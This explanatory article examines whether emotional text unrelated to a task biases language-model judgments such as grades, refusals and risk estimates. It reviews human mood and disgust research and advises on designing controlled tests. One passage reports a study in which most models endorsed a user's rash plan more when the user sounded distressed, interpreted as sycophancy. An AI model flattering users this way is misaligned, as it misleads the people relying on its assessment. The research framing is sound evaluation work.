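# Incidental emotional content in context as a hidden bias on model judgments

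## Emotion that has nothing to do with the task

Incidental emotional content is emotional text in a language model's input that has no bearing on the question the model is answering. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text piece by piece. People use these models to grade essays, advise on personal decisions, estimate risks and carry out tasks on a computer. Psychologists have studied since the early 1980s how passing moods bias human judgments of these kinds. Whether irrelevant emotional text biases models in a similar way is a newer question, and it is harder to state precisely than it looks because much emotional text is relevant to the task.

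Suppose a teacher marks coursework with the help of a model, all in one long conversation. The teacher pastes in Ruth's personal account of her brother's death, then Tom's essay on the causes of the First World War, and the model gives Tom 68 out of 100. Suppose the same essay would have got 74 if Ruth had written, at the same length and just as personally, about moving house. If a gap in either direction holds up over many essays and repeated runs, so that chance cannot explain it, then the bereavement has biased the grade.

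Earlier material in a conversation can affect a model's grading even without any emotional content. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course, first with no history and then in a single conversation that kept all earlier exchanges. The grades differed significantly (p < 0.001). With the reports in alphabetical order, agreement between the two methods on the students' relative standing was only 0.374, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the same model repeatedly graded the full set of 180 reports without history, agreement never fell below 0.67. Zhou and colleagues advise teachers to open a new session for each batch. The experiment did not test whether a sad report would affect later grades more than a dull one.

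In ordinary use, nobody would notice that Tom had lost six marks. The teacher sees one grade per essay and never sees the grade it would have got with different text before it. A mark of 68 is plausible, and the model will write plausible comments to go with it. There is also no firm standard to check it against. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports two models that tracked human scores equally well but disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1000 on the same essays. Correlation with human marks, a common check, cannot detect a uniform shift, because taking six marks off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged. Running the model again and averaging doesn't help if Ruth's account stays in the conversation, because, according to the audit, repetition makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias.

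Exposing the bias requires holding the essay fixed and changing only what surrounds it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) did this with labels. Anthropic's model Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, and Google's Gemini scored another text 0.28 lower under rival labels.

### Models, judges and agents

A model's context is all the input it has when it produces an answer, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's weights as the parameters that training adjusts and that largely determine its output for a given input. Chatting with a model does not normally change its weights, so Ruth's account can affect Tom's grade only while that account or a summary of it is still in the context.

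A model judge is a language model that someone uses to score or compare essays, answers or other models' outputs. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to be judged and C is the context around it, which may include the dialogue history. The sign ⊕ means the two are joined, in either order. P is the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation, and E is the resulting evaluation, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. In the teacher's case, x stays the same, C changes in a way that ought not to matter, and E changes. This could easily happen because the model receives x and C joined together, and nothing in the formula separates the essay from the text around it. Developers also use model judges to supply rewards when they train other models, so a biased score can affect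 those models as well as a student's grade.

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, reading mail and running code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. When emotional content shifts an agent's judgment, the result can be a purchase or a deleted file. Agents also get much of their context from messages and web pages that nobody chose with that judgment in mind.

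A refusal is a reply that declines or deflects a request, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Refusal belongs with grades and risk estimates because it also depends on a judgment, in this case about whether to help.

### Incidental and integral emotion

In the psychology paper *Emotion and Decision Making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) call a feeling integral when it arises from the decision at hand, such as fear of losing money when choosing between investments, and incidental when it comes from elsewhere, such as fear about giving a speech during the same choice. They consider integral feeling a "normatively defensible input" to a decision and incidental feeling irrelevant to it. In their example, a woman whose dog has just died can have $50 now or $100 in a month. Her grief may make her keener to take the money now, although the dog's death has no bearing on which offer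 is better. They write that people are typically unaware of this carryover.

The two kinds of emotion are hard to separate in practice. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a fundraiser shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The pang they feel at the photograph is integral to the decision to give, while their good mood from the sunshine is incidental. But the person may mistake that mood for part of their response to Rokia. Västfjäll and colleagues expect such mixtures to be common, since people are always in some mood and most options evoke some feeling themselves.

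For models, emotional text is incidental when the cause of the emotion has no bearing on the judgment. This can usually be settled by asking whether a judge who understands what the task is meant to measure, and who has no stake in pleasing anyone, would want to know about that cause before deciding. Courts use a similar idea. In Tennessee, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable (Tennessee Courts, 2022).

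Whether a text is incidental depends on the question. The death of Ruth's brother is irrelevant to the grade for Tom's essay but highly relevant to Ruth's request for an extension.

A reaction to the text can pass the test and still be unsound. Lerner and colleagues give the example of fear of flying, which is integral to the choice between plane and car but can lead people astray, because driving the same distance is more dangerous. US evidence law addresses the same problem. Federal Rule 403, which Justia's *Rule 403* (2013) reprints with its committee note, lets a court exclude even relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The note describes unfair prejudice as a tendency to prompt a decision "on an improper basis, commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one".

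If emotional text is irrelevant to the task, any reliable shift it causes in the model's answer is an error, and an experimenter can identify it without knowing the right answer. If the text is relevant, some shift may be correct, so the experimenter needs an independent estimate of how far and in which direction the answer should have moved before calling the observed shift a bias.

### Four places where the emotion can stand

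The clearest case is an unrelated earlier document, like Ruth's account. Tom didn't write it, it isn't about him, and no examiner would ask to see it. Even then, an experimenter has to check that the document contains no information relevant to the task. A moving obituary that names a disease gives the reader at least a little information about it, so it would be a poor choice before a question about how many people die of that disease. Emotion inside the essay being judged is different, because it can be relevant to the judgment. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that model judges tended to prefer answers without emotional elements, but since the emotion was part of the answers, that preference may be a defensible view of their style.

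A user's remark about their own day or state of mind usually has no bearing on the answer. Researchers like to put emotional content in such remarks because it is easy to control there. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of refusals, puts a calm or an anxious sentence in front of the same request. In one pair, both sentences begin "I form these sentences evenly" and then express either calm or anxiety. Across the 48 pairs, the anxious versions scored 2.73 points higher than the calm ones on a five-point scale of perceived distress. The anxiety is plainly irrelevant to a request to convert a recipe to metric units, but it may be relevant to a question about how many sleeping pills are safe, where a careful pharmacist would want to know about it.

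Small details of wording can also make an emotional remark more than incidental. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) puts one emotional sentence of five to eight words before an unchanged question. The instructions for writing these sentences include the question and a snapshot of its scenario, so a sentence could express fear or disgust about the subject of the question. The instructions also allow mild insults, and an insult aimed at the model conveys the user's attitude toward it as well as an emotion.

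The feelings of the person being judged are often evidence. If someone struck a stranger, whether they were frightened bears on a claim of self-defence. Jealousy may bear on motive, and remorse on what should happen next. A model that gives the same moral verdict with and without such facts has missed something, so its consistency is not a sign of fairness. Whether a feeling is relevant also depends on the task. Tom's own grief should not affect a grade that is supposed to measure only the essay, but it matters when deciding whether he should sit the exam this week.

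Experimenters can most easily misread the effect of distress when it is about the decision itself. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, gave six commercial models conversations in which a user was set on a rash plan. One user wanted to leave an office job to write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month in side income and six months of savings. In the neutral version, the user gave the facts over several turns. The distressed version kept the same facts and number of turns but added burnout, loneliness and desperation. Average endorsement of the plan, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 18.6 in the neutral version and 31.5 in the distressed one, and the increase was significant in five of the six models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 10.1 to 6.9, a change that chance could explain.

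Shin and colleagues hold what they call the objective facts constant and interpret the rise as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of the model's own assessment. But burnout is also a fact that an impartial adviser would want to know about. If the user feels unable to carry on in the present job, that counts in favour of leaving it, and it also suggests that the user's confidence in the plan is a poor guide. Opus treated burnout as a reason to doubt that confidence, and in one reply asked whether the user wanted to go to the new place or to escape from the old one. The other five models may well have responded badly, since despair does not increase the income from 500 followers. Even so, they were responding to integral emotion, so their shift does not measure how an unrelated bereavement would affect them.

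### How emotional text could move an answer

Emotional text can change a model's answer in at least three ways, none of which requires the model to feel anything.

The model may treat the text as evidence. In the teacher's conversation, it might confuse who wrote which piece, take Tom for the bereaved student and make allowances for him. When the emotion is relevant, using it as evidence is good judgment. Other material in a context can have similar effects. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites work in which persuasive cues, including majority opinions, raised model judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions.

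The text may also act as a cue about how to treat the user. A model that has learned to be gentle with people in distress might soften its reply because the user seems upset, regardless of how it judges the essay. Kinder wording is fine if the grade stays the same, but raising the grade is a problem because it should reflect only the essay, not the teacher's state of mind. In Shin's conversations, the user ends by asking the model to say it will be fine, so this cue is an obvious possible explanation for much of the rise.

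Finally, the text may alter the model's processing without serving as a reason. Everything in the context can affect the next word, so words about grief might change a score even if the model's written explanation cites only structure and sources. The best-known parallel in people is mistaking a mood for an opinion. In models, researchers have found internal directions that correspond to emotions and can manipulate them directly.

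*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) suggests that using an emotion as a reason is different from being altered by it. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. When a prompt tells the model to be afraid, it reasons that the gamble is better but declines it because the user wants to see fear. When the researchers instead add a "fear" direction to the model's internal activations, a technique called activation steering, the reasoning becomes panicky. They call the first pattern "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". In their tests, the small model Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when given the fear prompt, whatever the odds. Steering made it more mildly cautious, and its caution still varied with how good the gamble was. An unrelated bereavement in the context is neither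 an instruction to be afraid nor an outside change to the activations, so it is unclear which pattern its effect would resemble, if it had any.

The routes suggest different checks on Tom's 68. If the model took the death as evidence about him, adding a line stating that Ruth wrote the account should restore the marks. If it was being gentle or cautious with an apparently upset teacher, the effect should weaken when the same death appears in a news report about strangers. If the shift persisted after both changes and the model never mentioned it in its written reasons, that would point towards altered processing.

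## What experiments on people found, and where they found nothing

In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore argued in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* that people often evaluate something by checking how they feel about it. They proposed that an irrelevant mood can change a judgment because people can be wrong about what caused the feeling. Someone who is gloomy after a week of rain may take the gloom as a sign that their life is going badly. This theory, known as feelings-as-information, influenced forty years of experiments on well-being, risk and morality. Many of the early experiments found large effects in small groups. When other researchers repeated them with larger groups, the effects usually shrank and often disappeared.

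### The soundproof room and the weather

The main rival explanation at the time was that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, so a sad person asked about their life thinks of more bad things. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall designing an experiment for which the two explanations predicted different results. If memory was responsible, a sad mood should lower people's satisfaction with their lives regardless of what they believed had caused the mood. If people were treating the mood as information, it should matter less when they could attribute it to something irrelevant.

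Schwarz and Clore asked 61 undergraduates to write a vivid description of a happy or sad event in their lives while sitting in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that earlier students had felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, told others that it had made students feel "elated", and told the rest nothing about the room. The students thought the study was about memory for sounds and that the writing was a useful way to fill a 25-minute wait. Afterwards they rated how satisfied they were with their lives.

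Students who had described a sad event relied less on their low mood when they could blame the room for it, and more when they had been told the room made people elated. The sad memories were fresh in both cases, so memory alone could not explain the difference. What students were told about the room had no such effect after they described a happy event. Schwarz and Clore had expected it to matter more for bad moods, because they thought people have more need to explain a bad mood than a good one.

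A less artificial test used the weather. Interviewers who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 people from the student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a new spell of rain. Before the questions about life satisfaction, they asked some respondents, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" They told others that the study was about weather and mood, and said nothing about the weather to the rest. Respondents were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. On sunny days, mentioning it made no difference. The interviewers noticed that people were happier in the sun, but none realised that the remark about the weather had changed the answers.

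This is the standard example of discounting, in which people stop relying on a feeling once they notice that its source is irrelevant. Schwarz and Clore think people treat whatever comes to mind as relevant to what they are considering until something makes them doubt it. Moods are easy to misread because people seldom think about what caused them. An angry person is usually angry about something specific, and so is less likely to mistake the anger for a reaction to something else. Anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious source.

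If that is right, a human teacher who has just been saddened by Ruth's account of her brother's death should be able to mark Tom's essay fairly, because the reason for the sadness is obvious. The risk of bias would come later in the afternoon, when the teacher still feels low but is no longer thinking about why.

A bad mood can also make something look better. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been in an unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it compared well with the room. In another, people rated funny film clips more highly after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. The wording of the question matters too. Schwarz and Clore discuss experiments by Leonard Martin and colleagues on how people judge whether a sad story has succeeded in making them sad. People who feel happy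 conclude that it has failed, so they rate it lower. Schwarz and Clore reply that the good mood still indicates an enjoyable story, but that this is the wrong quality for a story meant to sadden.

### Larger tests of mood and life satisfaction

*The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) reported nine new experiments modelled on earlier studies of mood and life satisfaction. Each had between 118 and 401 participants, for a total of 2,046. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in the earlier research.

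Researchers can change people's moods, so a general failure to do so is unlikely to explain the null results. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) covering 874 samples and 53,509 participants, found that mood inductions had an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. But the absolute change is often modest. People who have just watched a sad film commonly still report a slightly positive mood, just less positive than before.

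The weather effect has also held up poorly. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the effect reported in 1983 was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. People who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse in the past year differ by only about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that rain makes a bigger difference than that, especially since weather has only a tiny effect on mood.

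Simonsohn cites research by John Feddersen and co-authors that matched weather records to about 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey, and describes the effect as basically zero. However, *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) reports "robust evidence" that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions may be accurate, because with that many answers an effect can be statistically clear and still far too small to matter. Anyone who tests a language model can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon and will face the same ambiguity.

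Simonsohn considers three reasons the surveys might have missed an effect. First, the surveys covered the whole year, whereas Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather should have had an unusually strong effect. But the difference in their data came from low ratings on rainy days, and those days fell in the middle of a rainy spell, as rainy days generally do. A study of a million Americans also found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Second, the Australians had answered many other questions first and might already have blamed their mood on something else, but the students in 1983 had also been judging things all day before the phone call. Third, a national sample might give noisier answers than a group of students, but the Australian answers varied slightly less.

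None of this shows that feelings-as-information is wrong, as Simonsohn accepts. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about people misreading their moods and that the surveys did not measure mood. The experiments by Yap and colleagues are a more direct challenge because they tested mood itself. They also make the evidence for discounting less secure, because if mood barely changes people's answers, there is little effect to reduce by drawing attention to the mood's cause.

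### Risk

Also in 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had read a short news story about a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often many other misfortunes occur. To their surprise, the increase was no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story. A story about a fatal fire contains some information about fires but none about leukaemia, so if it raises both estimates equally, the reader's mood explains the increase better than the information does.

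*Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports a similar pattern for everyday moods. In its three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 participants, people judged events more likely when the events matched their mood. A happy person, for example, thinks good weather is more likely than they would in a bad mood. The studies used moods people already had, so something else could have caused both the mood and the judgment. A run of bad luck, for instance, would make someone gloomy and give them reason to expect more of it.

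Both findings fit the rule that bad moods make the world look worse. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 that this rule ignores what each emotion implies about the situation. Fear involves a sense that the outcome is uncertain and out of one's control, while anger involves confidence about what happened and who was to blame, and a sense that people can control events. Lerner and Keltner therefore expected fearful people to overestimate risks and angry people to underestimate them, although both emotions are unpleasant, and their experiments supported this. An experimenter who averaged the two groups might find no effect.

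In several experiments, sad people have been willing to pay more for things than people in a neutral mood. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) note in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* that theories based only on whether a mood is good or bad predict the reverse. They repeated the experiment and found the effect again, so at least one result in this field has replicated.

Some studies of gambling and other risky choices have found that people in a good mood take more risks, while others have found that they take fewer. Results for bad moods are just as divided. One theory is that a good mood makes the gamble itself look good. Another is that happy people avoid gambles because a loss would spoil their mood. With both theories available, a researcher can explain almost any result after seeing it. The findings may conflict partly because some studies compare cheerful people with gloomy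 people, while others follow the same person through better and worse moods. There is no reason to expect the same answer from both comparisons.

Most of these experiments used material chosen to produce a single emotion, such as a frightening film clip, but real events can cause several at once. *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, 2025) compared the two kinds of material with 186 students at the University of Nottingham. One group watched a scene from the horror film *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor. Another watched real news reports about the 1990s outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, which the researchers expected to cause fear, sadness, disgust and anger together. The control group watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Each student then wrote a short response to the clip.

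The students then valued two lotteries, each with a £12 prize. They knew the chance of winning was 50% in one, but didn't know the chance in the other. For each lottery, they went down a list of 25 choices between playing and taking a guaranteed sum, and the point at which they switched to the guaranteed sum showed how much they valued the lottery. One of their choices counted for real, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

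Both emotional clips changed the prices, but only among men. The effect was stronger for the BSE reports than for the horror scene, and stronger when the chance of winning was unknown. If the 86 men were divided evenly, each group had fewer than 30, so the difference between men and women needs repeating, even though earlier studies had also reported such differences.

The students' own reports of their feelings make the result harder to interpret. The horror scene did frighten people, but those who reported more fear did not price the lotteries differently. For the BSE reports, Masters and colleagues found no reliable link between the prices and any emotion they measured. They conclude that specific emotions may not cause the effect. The writing exercise is another possible explanation. Students who saw the BSE reports wrote about how they felt about the risk of catching a similar disease,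 which made them think about risk just before they priced a risky lottery. The control group only commented on whether the clip worked as a wildlife documentary.

### Disgust and moral judgment

Researchers studying moral judgment came to favour disgust because it can arise without anyone having done wrong. People usually get angry because they think someone has behaved badly, so anger already involves a moral judgment. A bad smell can disgust people without any such judgment, so if it makes them condemn a theft more harshly, the disgust itself is the likely cause.

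*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reviews the early experiments. In the first, published in 2005, researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged misdeeds more severely when the description contained their word. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported harsher judgments from people who were exposed to "fart spray", sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a revolting scene from the film *Trainspotting*. In the last three cases, the effect appeared only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

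Many later experiments found an effect only under certain conditions, which differed between experiments. Some found it only for offences against purity, such as sexual taboos. Others found it only among people who had poor control of their attention or were bad at telling their emotions apart. In one experiment, disgusted people rejected more unfair offers of money, but only when they thought the offers came from people rather than a computer. Some of these limits may be real, but a researcher who checks enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance.

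Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on disgust and moral judgment, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average judgments divided by the standard deviation of the judgments. The average was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Disgust accounted for 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments.

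Even 0.11 may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Small experiments fairly often produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that do. Landy and Goodwin found a surplus of small published studies with big effects, which is one sign of such selection. They then used trim and fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing from the other side of the average and adds them back. It added ten, and the published average fell to −0.01.

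The method assumes that selective publication caused the imbalance, but small studies might also find larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as using stronger stimuli. The low average for unpublished studies supports the same conclusion without that assumption, although the gap between published and unpublished results could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence therefore allows for a very small effect but gives little reason to believe in a large one.

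The size of the effect also depended on how disgust was produced. Tastes and smells had the largest effects, and pictures and films had smaller ones. Reading about disgusting things, imagining them or recalling them had essentially no effect. The result for reading is the most relevant to anyone who plans to test a language model with a disgusting passage.

### What else the disgust experiments changed

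Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper limit because most of the experiments probably changed more than disgust. In the scene from *Trainspotting*, a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs. Viewers may disapprove of the addict as well as feel disgusted, and that disapproval could easily carry over to the next person they judge. Participants at the filthy desk may also have resented the experimenter for making them sit there. Landy and Goodwin think such resentment affects nearly all of these experiments to some degree, because the experimenter deliberately exposes people to something nasty without warning them.

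Comparing disgust with another unpleasant experience can show whether an effect comes from disgust itself. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had 77 students rate misdeeds while holding one gloved hand in a tub of lukewarm water, ice water or imitation vomit made from tinned soup, beans and fried gluten. The students were told the vomit was real. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.42 with lukewarm water, 3.62 with the vomit and 4.08 with ice water. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was statistically significant, though the difference between ice water and vomit came close (p = 0.06).

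Physical discomfort may have had more effect than disgust because it was stronger. Students with a hand in ice water rated their discomfort at 3.56 out of 7, while those with a hand in the vomit rated their disgust at 2.96. Olatunji and colleagues warn that earlier comparisons between disgust and sadness may have had the reverse problem. If one film clip disgusts people more than another saddens them, disgust will seem to have a special effect even if the difference is only due to its greater intensity.

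One study, *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, 2014), found that disgust made people more lenient. The researchers gave students in Singapore dilemmas in which harming one person would prevent a worse outcome. Before each dilemma, a disgusted or neutral face flashed on the screen for about 17 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it. The researchers expected the disgusted faces to make the harmful act less acceptable. Instead, the students called it acceptable 56% of the time after disgusted faces and 50% after neutral ones (d = 0.45). This surprised the researchers, so they repeated the experiment with a second group and got the same result.

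When the faces stayed on the screen long enough to see, they had no average effect. In both versions, though, people who were easily disgusted tended to become more accepting of the harm, while people who were not easily disgusted tended to become less accepting. Disgust was probably not responsible, because the students reported the same small increase in disgust whichever faces they had seen. The faces may have worked as social signals, as Ong and colleagues suggest, since a disgusted face is evidence that someone disapproves of something.

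Disgust has a clearer effect when it concerns the person being judged. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, Laurent and Li (2024) asked 275 people about a man, John, who had either shoplifted or masturbated in a shop's toilet. Some read that John liked to snack on dead skin from his feet, and others that he snacked on chips. On a seven-point scale of immorality, participants rated the skin-eater's character 4.59 on average and the chip-eater's 3.72 (d = 0.51). Ratings of what he had done and how much punishment he deserved did not differ significantly. This disgust is integral because it is about John, though his snacks are poor evidence of his morals. The effect on ratings of his character was almost five times the average for incidental disgust. If a disgusting detail in an experiment describes the person being judged, the experimenter could mistake the effect of integral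 disgust for that of incidental disgust.

### The bitter drink and the washed hands

Taste seemed to provide the best remaining evidence for an effect of incidental disgust. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, a sweet fruit punch or water, and then asked them to judge six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes. After excluding three people who had guessed the purpose, they found that the tonic, which only 15 people drank, made judgments much harsher than water (d = 1.09) or the punch (d = 1.22) did.

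In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies at eight universities. They used the original stories, and each team registered its plans before collecting data. The combined effects were much smaller than the original ones, with confidence intervals that included zero, and some went in the opposite direction. One analysis found harsher judgments after the bitter drink than after water, but not harsher than after the sweet drink. If disgust were the cause, judgments should have been harsher after the bitter drink than after either of the others. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that little or no evidence supports the claim that a disgusting taste makes people judge more harshly.

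A failed replication can itself be misleading, as a dispute over cleanliness and moral judgment shows. In 2008, Schnall and two colleagues reported two experiments, with 40 and 44 participants, in which people made more lenient moral judgments after washing their hands or reading words about cleanliness. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues list the original effects as −0.60 and −0.85 in *Reversals & Replications*, a crowd-sourced catalogue. Repeating the experiments with 208 and 126 people gave effects of −0.01 and 0.01.

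Schnall replied that the participants in the replication had too little room to differ. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in "Failed" Replications*, defends this objection. In the replication, 41% of the answers were at the top of the scale, "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original study. Someone who thinks an act is far worse than the scale can express will still choose the top answer after softening a little, so this ceiling effect can hide a real difference. The replicators responded that the distribution of answers was useful in itself because it showed how far the original finding generalised. Bressan thinks this misses the point, because the scenarios might have been unsuitable for the new participants.

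The objection is reasonable, but a ceiling only makes the failed replication less informative; it is not evidence that the effect exists. Most answers in the replication were below the top of the scale, so an effect as large as the original one should probably still have been partly visible. Bressan concedes that in this case nobody could show that the replication would have succeeded without the problem, and notes that participants' lack of effort may have mattered more.

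Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing items that people don't rate at the extremes of the scale. The students with their hands in tubs rated severe offences such as murder between 6.67 and 6.79 out of 7 in every condition, and rated harmless acts near zero, so only the moderate offences left room for a difference. For this reason, Ong and colleagues pretested 51 dilemmas and dropped the 11 with the most extreme ratings.

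### Noticing the source, and having to explain the judgment

Discounting is a convenient explanation when an experiment finds nothing. In a pilot study, Schnall and colleagues had people plunge an arm into a disgusting, gooey substance, which made no difference to their moral judgments. The researchers suggested that people had discounted the disgust because its source was so obvious. That may be true, but the people who drank the bitter tonic in 2011 must also have known what was disgusting them, and their result was among the largest in the literature at the time. Landy and Goodwin used that result to argue against the idea that tastes and smells work better because people notice them less. The result has since failed to replicate, which weakens their argument, and it remains unclear how much discounting explains.

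Experimenters can test discounting only if they decide in advance when it should happen. The 1983 experiments did this well by comparing people who were reminded of the source with people who were not. The theory would have failed if both groups had given the same answers. Explaining a failed experiment afterward by saying the source was too obvious does not test the theory in this way.

Accountability can also weaken the influence of an irrelevant emotion. In 1998, Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock used a film clip to make people angry, then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which someone had caused an injury. Anger made people more punitive, but less so if they expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Those people felt just as angry, but they paid more attention to the facts of the case, such as whether the harm was intended.

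Reminding people of the source of a feeling shows them that it is irrelevant, while holding them accountable makes them look for reasons they could defend. A teacher who must explain a mark to Tom's parents may therefore mark more fairly without realising that Ruth's account was upsetting. Both remedies would need to be tested separately on language models.

### What to expect from a test on a model

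The human studies suggest that an experimenter should expect a small shift or none. If marks in Tom's class have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would move an essay's mark by about one point. Tom's six-point loss would be an effect of 0.6, which is more typical of the early studies than the later ones. A model could show an effect that large, but the experimenter should first check whether the emotional passage contained useful information or the control passage differed in some other way. Detecting a one-point shift would take far more essays than the early studies had participants.

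Results from people are an uncertain guide to how text can affect a model. Reading about disgusting things had almost no effect on people's moral judgments, while smells and tastes seemed at first to have more. For people, a written passage is a weaker substitute for a smell, but this isn't true of a language model given only text, because it can't smell or taste. News stories did change people's risk estimates in a 1983 study, so risk estimates are a more promising place to look for an effect on models than moral condemnation.

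The experimenter should choose one emotion at a time and predict the direction of its effect beforehand. A set of passages labeled only "negative" could mix fear, which raises a risk estimate, with anger, which lowers it, and the average effect would be close to zero. The passages should also be about equally intense, or the strongest emotion will look like the most influential one. The experimenter should look for kinder or more hopeful answers as well as harsher or gloomier ones, because an unpleasant room can make people's own housing seem better. A bereavement in the context might similarly make the next essay look better by comparison.

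If feelings-as-information applied to models, an obviously unrelated passage should influence them less than one whose irrelevance is easy to miss. An experiment could test this by running both versions, each with a neutral control, and checking whether the difference between them is reliable. A model that ignores an obviously unrelated obituary might still be affected by a sad tone running through a long conversation.

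Selective publication could be a bigger problem for research on models than for research on disgust. Testing another model, emotion or prompt is easy, so a researcher can try dozens of combinations and report only the one that worked. Like the 2011 bitter-drink finding when it was new, a single striking result therefore deserves limited confidence until someone repeats it with new items and a plan fixed in advance.

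## Writing emotional test material and its controls

To find out whether Ruth's account of her brother's death changed Tom's mark, an experimenter has to write a sad text and comparison texts, which are harder to write. If Tom's mark drops when the account is in the conversation, grief is only one possible cause. The account also makes the conversation longer, and it may distract the model from the essay or lead it to recognise that it is being tested. To check each of these other explanations, the experimenter needs a version of the prompt that keeps the suspected cause and removes the grief.

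It is easiest to choose the judgment first, then where to put the emotional text, then the emotions, and then the matched versions, because these choices depend on one another. The last step is to check that the model registers the texts as intended.

### The judgment and the place

Writing the test material starts with choosing the judgment, because the judgment determines which emotions are incidental. The answer format also needs to show small shifts, which a mark out of 100 usually does. A yes-or-no verdict may miss them, because only close decisions are likely to change.

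Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured this in models that answer questions about pictures. They inserted unrelated Wikipedia passages and recorded each answer's margin, which is the log of the probability of "yes" minus the log of the probability of "no". A positive margin means the model favours "yes". If m₀ is the margin without the passage and m₁ the margin with it, the results lay close to a straight line:

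m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b

When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether an object was in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. On that line, a weak "yes" with a margin of 1.5 drops to −0.23 and becomes a "no", while a strong "yes" with a margin of 4 drops to 1.15 and stays a "yes". An experimenter who used only clear-cut cases would see no verdicts change and might wrongly conclude that the passage had no effect.

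The simplest place to put emotional text is before the request, as in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* and *EmoRSS*. But text placed there usually describes the user, and a model may simply be more lenient toward someone who seems upset.

Experimenters can put the emotional text further from the question by placing it in an earlier turn of the conversation. But the model normally replies to each turn, and a reply such as "I'm so sorry for your loss" adds more emotional text. To prevent this, they can write one bland reply in advance and use it in every version.

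Emotional text can also come from a retrieved document, a page that a search system fetches and adds to the context. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) reports that accuracy in answering questions about a passage can differ by up to 12–13% between neutral and happy text. But the emotional passage there also contains the answer, so its tone may just make the answer harder to find. A test of incidental emotion should put the emotional text in a second document, unrelated to the question.

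In tests of agents, the natural place for emotional material is tool output, the text that comes back when the agent runs a command or opens a file. For example, an agent looking for an invoice might open a furious email about a neighbour's hedge. The system prompt is the least suitable place because models are trained to follow the developer's instructions there, so a model may read a sad passage as an instruction to adopt a sad tone.

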